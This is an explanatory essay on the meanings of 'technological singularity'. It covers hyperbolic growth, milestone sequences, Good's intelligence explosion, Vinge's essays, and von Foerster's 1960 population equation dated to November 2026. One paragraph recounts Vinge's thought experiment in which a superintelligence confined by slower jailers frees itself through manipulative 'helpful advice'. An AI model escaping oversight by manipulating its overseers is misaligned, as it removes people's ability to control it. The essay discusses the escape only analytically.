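# What counts as a technological singularity, and whether a sequence of milestones can be one

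## What "singularity" means and what is in dispute

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point in history at which technology changes human life so deeply or so quickly that old ways of living and forecasting stop working. In most versions, the technology is machines more intelligent than people. This use of the word goes back to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958. Since then, futurists, physicists, economists and heads of technology companies have used it for different things. Some mean a date, others mean a few decades, and some count the beginnings of farming and industry as past singularities.

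Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the word in the literature. They include accelerating change in general, the arrival of superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the human in nearly every field), a limit to prediction, and progress that becomes infinite in a finite time. Sandberg added that few people, if any, think infinite progress plausible, yet the word makes critics assume that every version depends on it and dismiss them all as unphysical. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, asked whether the notion can be coherent when its users disagree about whether it is an event or a period and whether it has happened before. Eden thought a careful definition could make it coherent. The confusion arises partly because the word had two technical meanings before anyone applied it to history, and writers on technology have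 drawn on both.

### The word in mathematics and in physics

A mathematical singularity is a point at which a function is undefined or grows without limit. For example, y = 1/x has a singularity at x = 0. As x falls from 1 to 0.1 to 0.001, y rises from 1 to 10 to 1,000, and it grows without limit as x gets closer to 0. At x = 0 itself, y has no value, because division by zero is undefined. If the horizontal axis is time, a singularity falls on a date. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2024), a quantity has a singularity at a finite date t* if it goes to infinity as time approaches t*. This is usually called a finite-time singularity.

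In physics a singularity is a breakdown of space and time, and the familiar example is a black hole. Lumen Learning's *Black Holes*, a chapter of an astronomy textbook, describes the simplest kind of black hole as a singularity surrounded by an event horizon. At the singularity, in the centre, the matter of a collapsed star shrinks to zero volume and infinite density according to present theory, and the known laws of physics fail. The event horizon is the boundary inside which nothing, not even light, can escape. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, it is about 3 kilometres from the centre. The horizon has no solid surface, so an astronaut falling into a very massive black hole goes straight through it, and his own watch runs normally. A distant observer receives his signals at longer and longer intervals and seems to see him freeze at the edge.

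Physicists also disagree about the singularity at the centre of a black hole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), some would rather not use the noun "singularity", because a "thing" can't have a location where geometry breaks down. Under the most widely accepted criterion, a spacetime is singular if a traveller's path through it could end after a finite time, with no way of continuing. So even in physics it is doubtful whether a singularity is a point.

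Writers on technology use the centre of a black hole as an analogy for the point where a measure stops being meaningful. Eden's example is IQ, which would be useless for describing minds vastly more intelligent than any human one. Writers also use the black hole's horizon to express the ideas that one cannot go back and that one cannot see ahead.

### Which change, how long, and how many

People who use the word "singularity" disagree about what kind of change counts as one, whether it happens at a point in time or over a period, and whether there can be more than one.

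People disagree about what kind of change counts. Some require a change that nobody can undo, some require one that nobody can foresee, and some require only one that is faster than people can follow. The image of the horizon conflates the first two. An astronaut who crosses a black hole's horizon can never come back, but physicists can calculate how gravity will stretch him from head to foot and squeeze him from the sides. The winner of a very close election is hard to predict even the day before, but voters can replace the winner at the next election. A change can also be fast without being irreversible or unpredictable. A modern printing press runs too fast for the eye to follow, but it does exactly what its operator expects and stops at the press of a button.

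Definitions based on different properties can also contradict each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted writers on the singularity into three schools, each with a modest claim and a strong one. In its strong form, the accelerating-change school holds that technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when artificial intelligence will arrive. The event-horizon school holds that people cannot predict what a mind superior to their own will do, just as predicting the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue would require playing as well as it does. The third school expects an intelligence explosion, I. J. Good's idea that machines able to design better machines would set off a rapid chain of improvement, which would break the smooth curves. Extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival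 of machines smarter than people, therefore contradicts both of the other schools.

Yudkowsky thought the modest claims were reasonably compatible. But the chess example does not fully support the strong claim about prediction. A spectator who could not predict Deep Blue's individual moves could still have safely bet that it would beat an ordinary player. A future may likewise be unpredictable in its details but fairly predictable in its outcome, so a definition based on unpredictability has to specify whether it refers to the details or the outcome.

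It is equally unsettled whether a singularity is a point in time or a span. The entry on the term at LessWrong, a discussion forum, gives meanings ranging from a period of rapid change, which would last for years, to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which would have at least a rough date. The difference is partly one of scale, since twenty years look like a point on a chart of the history of life but make up a large part of a career. Still, a moment when something happens is different from a stretch during which things happen quickly. A point also doesn't have to involve infinity. One of the meanings on Sandberg's list puts the singularity at the middle of an S-shaped curve, when progress is fastest and starts to slow, and every quantity on that curve stays finite. Yudkowsky objected that this version is only a definition and gives no reason to care about that moment.

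How many singularities there can be depends largely on how the word is defined. If a singularity requires superintelligence, farming was not one. If it requires only a change that nobody could undo or foresee, farming has a decent claim to be one, and perhaps language does too. If it means the date at which a particular curve goes to infinity, there may be one for every fitted curve.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

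Exponential growth has a constant doubling time and never reaches infinity at a finite date, although in everyday speech any very fast growth is called "exponential". Hyperbolic growth has the form C/(t* − t), where C is a constant, t is the current date and t* is the date at which the quantity becomes infinite. Its doubling time shrinks as t* approaches. The table follows two quantities that both start at 1 and reach 2 after fifty years.

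| Value | Year reached, exponential | Year reached, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 100 | 75 |
| 8 | 150 | 87.5 |
| 16 | 200 | 93.75 |
| 1,024 | 500 | 99.9 |
| about 1 million | 1,000 | about 50 minutes before year 100 |

The hyperbolic quantity here is 100/(100 − t). Its doublings take 50 years, then 25, then 12.5, and infinitely many occur before year 100. For year 150 the formula gives −2, which makes no sense as the size of a population or an economy. The exponential quantity is finite at every date. The "knee" where its chart seems to turn suddenly upwards moves when the scale of the axis changes.

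Sandberg discusses a growth law that covers both cases, X′ = gX^φ, where X is the quantity, X′ is its rate of increase, and g and φ are constants. When φ = 1, the quantity grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. When φ = 2, the percentage rises in proportion to the quantity. In the table's hyperbolic column, it is 1% a year when the value is 1, 2% when it is 2 and 4% when it is 4. For any φ above 1, the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date, which depends strongly on φ. If the quantity starts at 1 and initially grows at 1% a year, the singularity is 100 years away for φ = 2, 1,000 years away for φ = 1.1 and 10,000 years away for φ = 1.01.

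Writers disagree about how to interpret a model that predicts infinity at a finite date. Sandberg cites economists who reject such models because infinite knowledge in a finite time is impossible, and who accept only the exponential case. Sandberg finds this too strict, because a model can fit the present and the near future well and stop applying before the date arrives. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes, go further and treat the infinity as a sign that "an important transition or change of regime" is coming.

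Bellina and colleagues doubt that the date is evidence even of a coming change of regime. Real populations and inventions come in whole numbers, and a growth law that proceeds in steps does not reach infinity at any finite date. For example, if the table's hyperbolic quantity grows in jumps of 25 years, each computed from the value at the start of the jump, it reaches about 3.7 in year 100 and about 19 in year 150. The growth is still explosive, but nothing special happens in year 100. The equation also leaves out whatever might force a slowdown, such as a shortage of resources. This seems a sound objection to predicting a change of regime at t* from the fitted curve alone.

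### When a sequence of milestones has a limit

Some authors list milestones, which they count as major steps in the history of life, society or technology, and study the gaps between them instead of measuring a continuous quantity. Suppose the first gap is d years long and each later gap is q times the one before, so that the gaps are d, dq, dq² and so on, where q is the interval ratio. If q is below 1, the gaps have a finite sum, S. Multiplying S by q gives the same sum without its first term, so S − qS = d and S = d/(1 − q).

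With a first gap of 100 years and q = 1/2, the gaps are 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, and they add up to 200 years. Every later milestone, however many there are, falls within 200 years of the first. The end of that period is the limit date, t*. This date depends heavily on q. With the same first gap and q = 0.9, it falls 1,000 years after the first milestone. In *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (2005), the physicist Panov wrote such a sequence as tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ, where T is a length of time and α is 1/q, and called t* the "singularity of the evolution".

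q need not be below 1. *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) describes the major leaps in the evolution of different groups of organisms with a similar law, in which the ratio between successive gaps is constant. Some lineages speed up towards a critical date, while others, including the echinoderms (starfish, sea urchins and their relatives), slow down after a critical date in the past.

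Gaps between milestones can keep shrinking without there being a limit date. For example, gaps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 centuries and so on get steadily shorter, but their total eventually passes any number. This is because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, and so is the sum of the next four terms, the sum of the eight after those, and so on. The total grows slowly. It takes 12,367 gaps to cover the first thousand years, by which time the gaps last about three days. This sequence differs from the earlier one because the ratio of each gap to the previous one rises towards 1 (1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ...) instead of staying constant. Both sequences begin with gaps of 100 and 50 years, so three milestones are not enough to distinguish them.

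The two sequences correspond to the two kinds of growth. In the sequence without a limit, the gaps eventually halve about every 69 years, so the rate of milestones doubles in the same time and grows exponentially. When q is constant and below 1, the rate grows hyperbolically. If a milestone has just occurred and x years remain until t*, the remaining gaps must add up to x. By the formula for the sum, the next gap divided by (1 − q) equals x, so the next gap is (1 − q)x. The rate is one milestone per gap, or C/x with C = 1/(1 − q). If q = 1/2, then C = 2, and the next milestone is 100 years away when 200 years remain and 5 years away when 10 remain. Bellina and colleagues fit a curve of the form C/(t* − t) to the rates in two published lists of milestones.

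They also point out that in such lists the rate of milestones is hyperbolic, but not their number. The number grows very slowly until just before the end. In the example with q = 1/2, the tenth milestone after the first comes 71 days before t*, the twentieth about 100 minutes before, and the thirtieth about six seconds before. To reach its limit date, the sequence would need infinitely many more milestones in those six seconds, each a major step in history. No real sequence of discoveries or revolutions can do that, so eventually the ratio must change or the milestones must stop.

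Every milestone falls before the limit date t*, and there is no last milestone. Philosophers call the completion of infinitely many steps in a finite time a supertask, a term that James Thomson coined in 1954, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016). In Thomson's example, which Gwiazda retells in *Two concepts of completing an infinite number of tasks*, somebody switches a lamp on after one minute, off after another half minute, on again after another quarter, and so on. Thomson believed that asking whether the lamp is on or off at two minutes exposed a contradiction. The usual reply, due to Paul Benacerraf, is that the switchings before two minutes don't determine the lamp's state at two minutes. Likewise, a sequence of milestones can fix the date t* without implying anything about what happens on it.

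Milestones can therefore play different roles in an account of the singularity. On the limit reading, the singularity is the date on which a sequence of milestones converges, and the milestones only lead up to it. On the span reading, it is a period of very fast change, and milestones fall inside it. On the plural reading, the major milestones are themselves singularities, because each great transition, such as farming or industry, counts as one.

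## The threshold described by von Neumann, Good and Vinge

In its oldest sense, the singularity is a threshold between one kind of life and another. The main texts are a remark of von Neumann's, a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, and two pieces by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who quoted von Neumann and Good as forerunners. The three men had different thresholds in mind. Von Neumann spoke of an end to human affairs in their present form, Good of a machine that outdoes every person, and Vinge of a greater intelligence that people could not understand.

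### Von Neumann's remark

The evidence for von Neumann's view is a single sentence in an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever-accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live, which gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which human affairs "as we know them, could not continue". He did not date the conversation or the singularity, and he did not mention intelligent machines.

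The word "singularity" may be Ulam's own. He quoted von Neumann in the sentence before, but here he paraphrased an undated conversation with his friend. The correspondence of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) includes a draft of the obituary that Ulam sent in December 1957 to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the institute where von Neumann had worked. Ulam said he had written it in haste and asked what to omit or add. The draft already had the sentence about the singularity in its final wording, and Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word of the article. The letters therefore don't show which words von Neumann chose.

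Taken literally, Ulam's sentence means only that progress appears to be approaching a singularity. That appearance could be wrong, because progress can accelerate forever without approaching one, as exponential growth does. Even if it is right, the sentence gives no way to work out when the singularity will come.

"Essential singularity" is also a technical term, which both mathematicians knew. The function 1/x has a milder singularity at x = 0, called a pole, where its size grows without limit as x approaches 0 from any direction. The function e^(1/x) has an essential singularity there. It goes to infinity as x approaches 0 through positive numbers, but to zero as x approaches through negative ones. If x can also be a complex number, the function takes every value except zero arbitrarily close to x = 0. "Essential" has an everyday meaning too, and a casual phrase in an obituary is weak evidence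 that the technical one was intended. If it was, the term would be a good image for a future that could turn out in any way at all.

Ulam's sentence is about whether a way of life can continue, not whether anyone can foresee what replaces it. Villagers in a valley about to become a reservoir know that their life there can't continue, and they may know the exact date it will end. Vinge later read more into von Neumann's remark. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he took it to mean that technology would become so advanced that the situation would be unknowable.

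### Good's intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set out the mechanism behind many later accounts of the singularity, but he never used the word. His term was "intelligence explosion". The argument takes up one paragraph of a long paper that is mostly about memory, meaning and the brain. Its steps are these:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
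2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The argument does not show that anyone can build the first such machine. Good addressed that point in reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that a machine with the intelligence of a man would be pointless, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money. He gave no calculation. He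 also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but the argument is about what such a machine would do if someone built it, so it does not depend on the date.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design something better than people could, but it may still be unable to improve much on itself. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is better by one unit on some scale, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. The total improvement then never exceeds two units, however many generations follow. Good also compares the machine with any one person, but a large group with shared knowledge would presumably have built it. Outdoing each member of the group is easier than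 outdoing all of them together, although enough copies of the machine might manage it.

Good's definition also requires more than his argument does. The explosion depends only on skill at machine design, so a machine that was worse than people at other tasks could still start one. His earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), sets a lower threshold, where the explosion begins once a machine is "good enough" for people to set it to work designing a better one. This could happen well before any machine surpasses people at everything, so machines may reach the two thresholds at different dates.

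History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits the 1965 paper with the concept, though it notes that the name came later. The credit is fair if the concept is runaway improvement by machines, but much less fair if it is a limit to what people can foresee. Good did expect the explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way". Using an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world, he suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, but he was unsure whether that value would be positive or negative. He treated this uncertainty as a result of building the machine, however, and not as part of its definition.

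### Vinge's singularity

Vinge combined Good's mechanism with Ulam's word. He recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, and the earliest printed example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*. In that column, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He thought that science-fiction writers had already run into this problem, because a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

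Vinge's comparison is with the centre of a black hole, although later writers, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, have preferred the event horizon. An essay published by the Long Now Foundation quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that at the singularity the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down. Vinge's image therefore suggests that our theories will stop working, which is worse than the lack of information that a horizon causes.

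Vinge (1993) developed the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He expected the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence to cause a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. He listed several ways such entities might arise. Computers might "wake up" and be superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might do so together with its users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

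All but the biological route depended largely on better computer hardware, and Vinge concluded from the trend in hardware that the event would come within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He added that he might be wrong if, as some researchers thought, a single neuron did far more computing than most of their colleagues believed. In that case, the computers of the early 1990s might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and the singularity might never happen.

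Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that history would reach "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can try out possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Minds that ran such trials much faster than people do would differ from people as much as people differ from animals, and they could create more intelligent successors in ever shorter times.

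Vinge's statements about what makes the event a singularity do not quite agree. He thought von Neumann had only normal progress in mind, whereas for him superhumanity was "the essence of the Singularity". Later in the same essay he described the intellectual runaway as the essence. In *Wired* in 1995, in a passage collected by Elon University, he said it was called a singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Vinge expected a superhuman mind, a runaway and an unknowable future to arrive together, but they need not. A machine slightly more intelligent than any person might find it very hard to design its own successor, and life with that one machine might be fairly easy to predict.

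### If the mark is unpredictability

Whether a future is unpredictable depends on who is predicting it, when, and with what theories. Nobody in 1700 could have described the year 2000, but people in 1995 described it quite well. A definition that relies on unpredictability therefore has to specify who is predicting and when. For people who keep learning, the limit of what they can foresee usually moves forward as they approach it.

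Whether the edge always recedes depends on the kind of growth. Suppose people can see ahead only to the next doubling of technology. If technology grows exponentially and doubles every fifty years, the edge is always fifty years away and nobody reaches it. If growth is hyperbolic and goes to infinity in year 100, as in the earlier table, people can see fifty years ahead in year 0 but only 25 years ahead in year 50, and the edge approaches year 100. Someone who could see ten doublings ahead could see further, but not past year 100. All forecasters have the same final limit only when growth is hyperbolic, and that limit comes entirely from the growth equation.

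Vinge did not propose such an equation. He wrote that the change would discard all previous rules "from the human point of view". This qualification matters because some of the routes he described involve enhancing people. Someone whose mind grew along with the technology would presumably replace old theories with better ones and find the new world no stranger than most people find theirs. An unenhanced neighbour might understand very little of it, so the same event would be a singularity only for the neighbour. In *Technological Singularity*, another version of the essay, Vinge wrote that "our old models" must be discarded, which leaves room for new ones.

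The definition is coherent even though it depends on the observer, just as "out of sight" is a clear expression even though what is out of sight depends on who is looking. But anyone who declares that the singularity has begun, as some heads of technology companies did in 2026, needs to say for whom.

Vinge predicted that the world after the singularity would have extremely fast networks and minds able to copy and merge parts of themselves, so he can't have meant "completely unknowable" literally. One contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* argued for the weaker claim that people might be able to draw simple conclusions about minds far beyond their own. Insects, similarly, know nothing of the richness of human life, yet they deal with the human behaviour that affects them well enough to survive. This seems right, so a definition based on unpredictability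 has to specify how much must become unforeseeable, as with Deep Blue's chess.

Failed forecasts are also too common to mark a singularity by themselves. Ulam recalled that most of von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War and the fighting itself were amazingly correct. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely almost immediately, but it did not come. His theories had failed, but nobody would call the late 1940s a singularity for that reason.

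### If the mark is a greater intelligence

Whether a greater-than-human intelligence exists does not depend on who is asking. Good's definition is the clearer one here. One could give a machine and the most capable people the same intellectual tasks and compare the results. "Far surpass" is vague, and nobody can list every intellectual activity, but a single important task at which people still did better would show that the machine had not crossed the threshold.

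Vinge's version is harder to test because he allowed so many routes to superhuman intelligence. He remarked in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. By that standard superhuman intelligence already existed, yet Vinge clearly did not think the singularity had happened. He also spoke of computers being "awake", which adds a condition that a test of ability might not detect.

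Vinge distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is equivalent to a human mind but runs much faster, from a "strongly superhuman" one, which is better in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might think for a thousand years without reaching any human insight. Anyone checking whether the threshold has been passed needs to know which sort counts. Vinge thought the strong sort was the better guide to life after the singularity, but he did not make it part of the definition.

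A greater intelligence could exist without transforming anything, for instance if its builders kept it locked away. Vinge answered a version of this objection from the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that rules or physical confinement would let people use such machines safely. In Vinge's thought experiment, a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does would, over years of his own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. This supports the claim that confinement would fail, but it does not show that the mere existence of a greater mind transforms the world. Anyone who defines the singularity by greater intelligence must therefore argue separately that great changes would follow.

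Vinge's comment on von Neumann shows that he defines the Singularity by greater-than-human intelligence, though its name and much of its drama come from unpredictability. Without superhuman minds, he wrote, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". That world could be bewildering and hard to forecast, yet he declined to call it the Singularity. Good relied on greater intelligence from the start. Von Neumann's remark, as Ulam reported it, relies on neither greater intelligence nor unpredictability, since its condition is that human affairs can't go on as they are.

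### Where milestones come in

Von Neumann's remark presupposes a series of changes, because acceleration can only be seen across several changes. However, Ulam named none of them and gave no intervals between them. In his sentence, the series seems to approach the singularity, which is close to the limit reading, but he gives no date for the limit.

The threshold that Good and Vinge describe requires only one event. Vinge imagined that it might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would think they were just adjusting some parameters. He used earlier developments only as evidence that the event was approaching. He based his dates on the trend in hardware, and he expected to see symptoms beforehand, such as the automation of more and more skilled jobs and the faster spread of new ideas. But a superhuman mind built without any of these developments would still have met his definition.

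In their accounts, the important sequence begins at the threshold, with each machine designing the next. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine takes a year to design its successor, and each later machine takes half as long as the one before. The generations then converge on a limit date two years after the first machine arrives. "The singularity" could refer to either the first machine's arrival or the limit date, which are different events. If every generation takes a year, there is no limit date, even if each machine is twice as capable as the last.

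Good gave no figures for these intervals. Vinge said that they would shrink, but shrinking intervals don't necessarily lead to a limit date. He also called the runaway "exponential", and exponential growth, taken literally, does not become infinite by any date. He left open how long the change would take. In 1993 he wondered what the world would be like a month or two after the breakthrough, or a day or two. His lecture outline *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* contrasts gradual "soft takeoffs" with sudden "hard takeoffs" and asks how long the transition will last. In a soft takeoff, the first greater-than-human mind would mark only the start of a change that went on for years.

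## Von Foerster's population equation and its date of 13 November 2026

Unlike Good and Vinge, the physicist Heinz von Foerster had an equation that went to infinity, and its date has now passed. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to estimates of the world's population over two thousand years and found that the curve became infinite late in 2026. Their title gives the day as Friday 13 November. They also used the word "singularity" in its mathematical sense.

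### From cooperation to an infinite population

The derivation starts from ordinary growth. A population of size N grows by aN per year, where a is the birth rate minus the death rate. If a is constant, growth is exponential. In most species, a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and attract predators. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply quickly at first, and then their number levels off.

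Von Foerster and his two co-authors argued that people may be different. People can communicate, so they can form coalitions and work against nature instead of against each other. A larger population might cooperate more effectively and live better, in which case a would rise with N. The authors tentatively wrote this as a = a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants to work out from the data. The rest is calculus:

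1. The yearly growth aN becomes a₀N^(1 + 1/k). This is the law X′ = gX^φ from Sandberg's overview, with φ = 1 + 1/k. Since φ is above 1, N becomes infinite at a finite date, t*.
2. Let τ be the number of years left until t*. Integrating the law gives N^(−1/k) = (a₀/k)τ.
3. Solving for N gives N = K/τ^k, where K = (k/a₀)^k.

If k = 1, this is the hyperbola C/(t* − t), which Andrey Korotayev later compared with curves fitted to milestones. The growth rate a is k/τ, so with k near 1 it is about 1% a year when a century remains and 10% a year when ten years remain.

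The infinity comes from assuming that a can rise forever, and the argument about coalitions does not support that assumption. Cooperation might raise the growth rate only up to some ceiling. If the ceiling were 3% a year, growth would eventually become exponential and there would be no singularity. There must be a ceiling, because a is the birth rate minus the death rate. Even if nobody died, the population could grow no faster than people had children.

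### The fit and the date

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out those that seemed to copy one another. They chose the three constants by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors, and found K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.990 and t* = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. The typical (root mean square) deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7%. For 1960, 66.87 years before t*, the formula gives about 2.8 billion people and a growth rate of 1.5% a year.

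This is a remarkably good fit for a formula with three constants, over a period in which the population grew more than tenfold. But nobody counted the world's people in the year 1, and the older figures are scholars' guesses. The small deviation shows only that the curve agrees with these guesses, which may themselves be off by much more than 7%.

The margin of 5.5 years also holds only if the equation has the right form and the trend lasts. The date is less certain if the other constants can vary with it. *Doomsday* gives k = 0.990, but a date of about 2100 with k = 1.17 also fits reasonably well by eye on *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page where readers can adjust the curve.

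The three authors offered a historical argument for trusting the date. With the formula and the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The authors thought they could predict it to within about ten. Most of this improvement came from being closer to the date. The error would have been about a quarter of the years remaining for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about a seventh for Napoleon and the authors.

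Von Foerster and his colleagues also ran the formula backwards, for fun. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They explained that their assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back. They therefore accepted that the equation stops applying in the distant past, where it gives an impossible answer, but the infinite population it gives for 2026 is at least as impossible.

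The decimal in 2026.87 corresponds to a few days in mid-November, including Friday the 13th, von Foerster's 115th birthday. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* (2026) treats the choice of date as a joke, which seems likely, since the margin of error spanned eleven years.

### The doublings as milestones

Each doubling of the population can serve as a milestone, and the formula makes the gaps between doublings shrink by a constant ratio q. The population doubles when τ has fallen to 2^(−1/k) of its earlier value, and q equals this fraction. With k = 0.990, q is 0.497, so each doubling takes 0.503 of the remaining time. (The original paper gives 0.445, apparently an arithmetic slip, since its own formula yields 0.503.) Starting from 1960, the doublings fall in 1993, 2010, 2018 and 2022, and the full sequence of gaps adds up to the 66.87 years between 1960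 and t*.

Counting triplings instead gives a q of about 0.33, and counting every 10% increase gives about 0.91, but all these sequences converge on the same date because they come from the same curve. A list of inventions and revolutions does not come from such a curve, so its limit date may well depend on the choice of milestones.

The next table compares the formula with the dates on which the population reached each size, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

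| World population | Year by the formula | Actual year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1838 | about 1800 |
| 2 billion | 1933 | 1927 |
| 4 billion | 1980 | 1974 |
| 8 billion | 2003 | 2022 |
| 16 billion | 2015 | not expected |

The world's population actually took about 127 years to double, then 47, then 48. The doubling times stopped shrinking, and the population may never double again. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* reports that the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the population at 8.2 billion in 2024 and projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The formula gives about 27 billion for 2020. It gives 131 billion for the middle of 2025, which is the figure in NDTV's *The World Was Supposed To End Today* (2026).

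The prediction is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. If t* is 2032, the late end of its range, and the other constants stay the same, the formula still gives about 33 billion people for November 2026.

For thirty years, though, the prediction did well. In 1975 a review in *Science* compared the formula's figure of 3.65 billion with an actual population of 3.97 billion, according to Blu Radio's *El estudio científico de 1960 que revela la fecha exacta* (2026), and some researchers wondered whether growth was even faster than predicted. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (2010), the mathematician Brad Willms found that the population was still ahead of the prediction in 1994, halfway to the date. The historian Alan MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), says it began to fall behind around 1993.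 The two accounts barely conflict, since the actual and predicted curves cross at about then.

However, the growth rate began to fall long before the population dropped below the formula's prediction. The rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, as IBTimes UK notes, when the formula required only about 1.6%. From then on the actual rate fell while the required rate rose, and by 1984 the formula required faster growth than the world had ever had. The population stayed above the prediction for another decade only because it had built up a lead. "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", a 1987 piece in *Science* by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby (listed in his *Papers on World Population*), was correct about the size of the population, but the growth rate had been falling for 24 years.

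Anyone who checks a predicted singularity against the level of a quantity can therefore notice decades late that the prediction is wrong. The growth rate is the better test, because the equation describes how that rate changes.

### What the authors meant by it

Demographers did not like the paper. SciTechDaily quotes letters to *Science* that called it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961) contains a first batch of letters and the authors' reply. Later that year the demographer Ansley Coale wrote that most of his colleagues had taken the paper as a joke and that the theory could not withstand scrutiny. According to Sciencing, von Foerster and his co-authors answered that births and deaths alone may be enough to describe fruit flies but not people, and that Coale should ask a physicist for help if the equations still confused him.

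The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) quotes another critic, Harold Dorn, who predicted in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". The formula held up longer than Dorn expected. In the 1970s and 1980s it did better than most demographers' projections, and textbooks often cited it at face value. In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry used it to tell a Canadian parliamentary committee that the world would need pesticides to feed so many people.

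Whether the equation counts as a failed forecast depends partly on whether it was meant as a forecast. The paper's subtitle makes the result conditional, since the population approaches infinity only "if it grows as it has grown" over two millennia. According to *Time* (1960), von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and used the equation to get people's attention. He wanted a control mechanism, which he and his co-authors called a "peoplo-stat", to hold the population at a chosen level. They proposed roughly halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family, and mentioned a heavy tax on larger families as one method.

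A false condition doesn't refute a conditional statement, so the population's failure to reach infinity doesn't refute the authors. But they also wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and that they had "considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations. They proposed a mechanism too, in which a larger population grows at a faster rate. After 1963 the population rose from about three billion to eight billion while its growth rate fell, which counts against the mechanism however one reads the title.

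### Why growth slowed

The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, the reduction the authors asked for, and MacEachern says that the world began to follow their recommendation. This happened without a peoplo-stat. China and India did adopt coercive policies, but the economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that birth rates would probably have fallen without those policies, because they had already been falling for decades in most of the world. Contraception, women's education and paid work, and the move from farms to cities all contributed.

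Spears thinks the 1960 paper misunderstood where growth came from. Better food, sanitation and medicine kept more children alive, so the death rate fell while the birth rate stayed high. That can happen only once, because the death rate can't fall below zero and parents tend to have fewer children when most survive. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told the magazine that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

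The writer Scott Alexander drew a different lesson in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019). He described a historical feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, the ideas improved technology, and better technology fed more people. He argued that the loop broke around 1960, when technology kept improving and making people richer, but richer people no longer had more children. Alexander thought that artificial intelligence might restore the loop. If money can buy machines that do research, more wealth again means more researchers, even if each machine is not much cleverer than a person.

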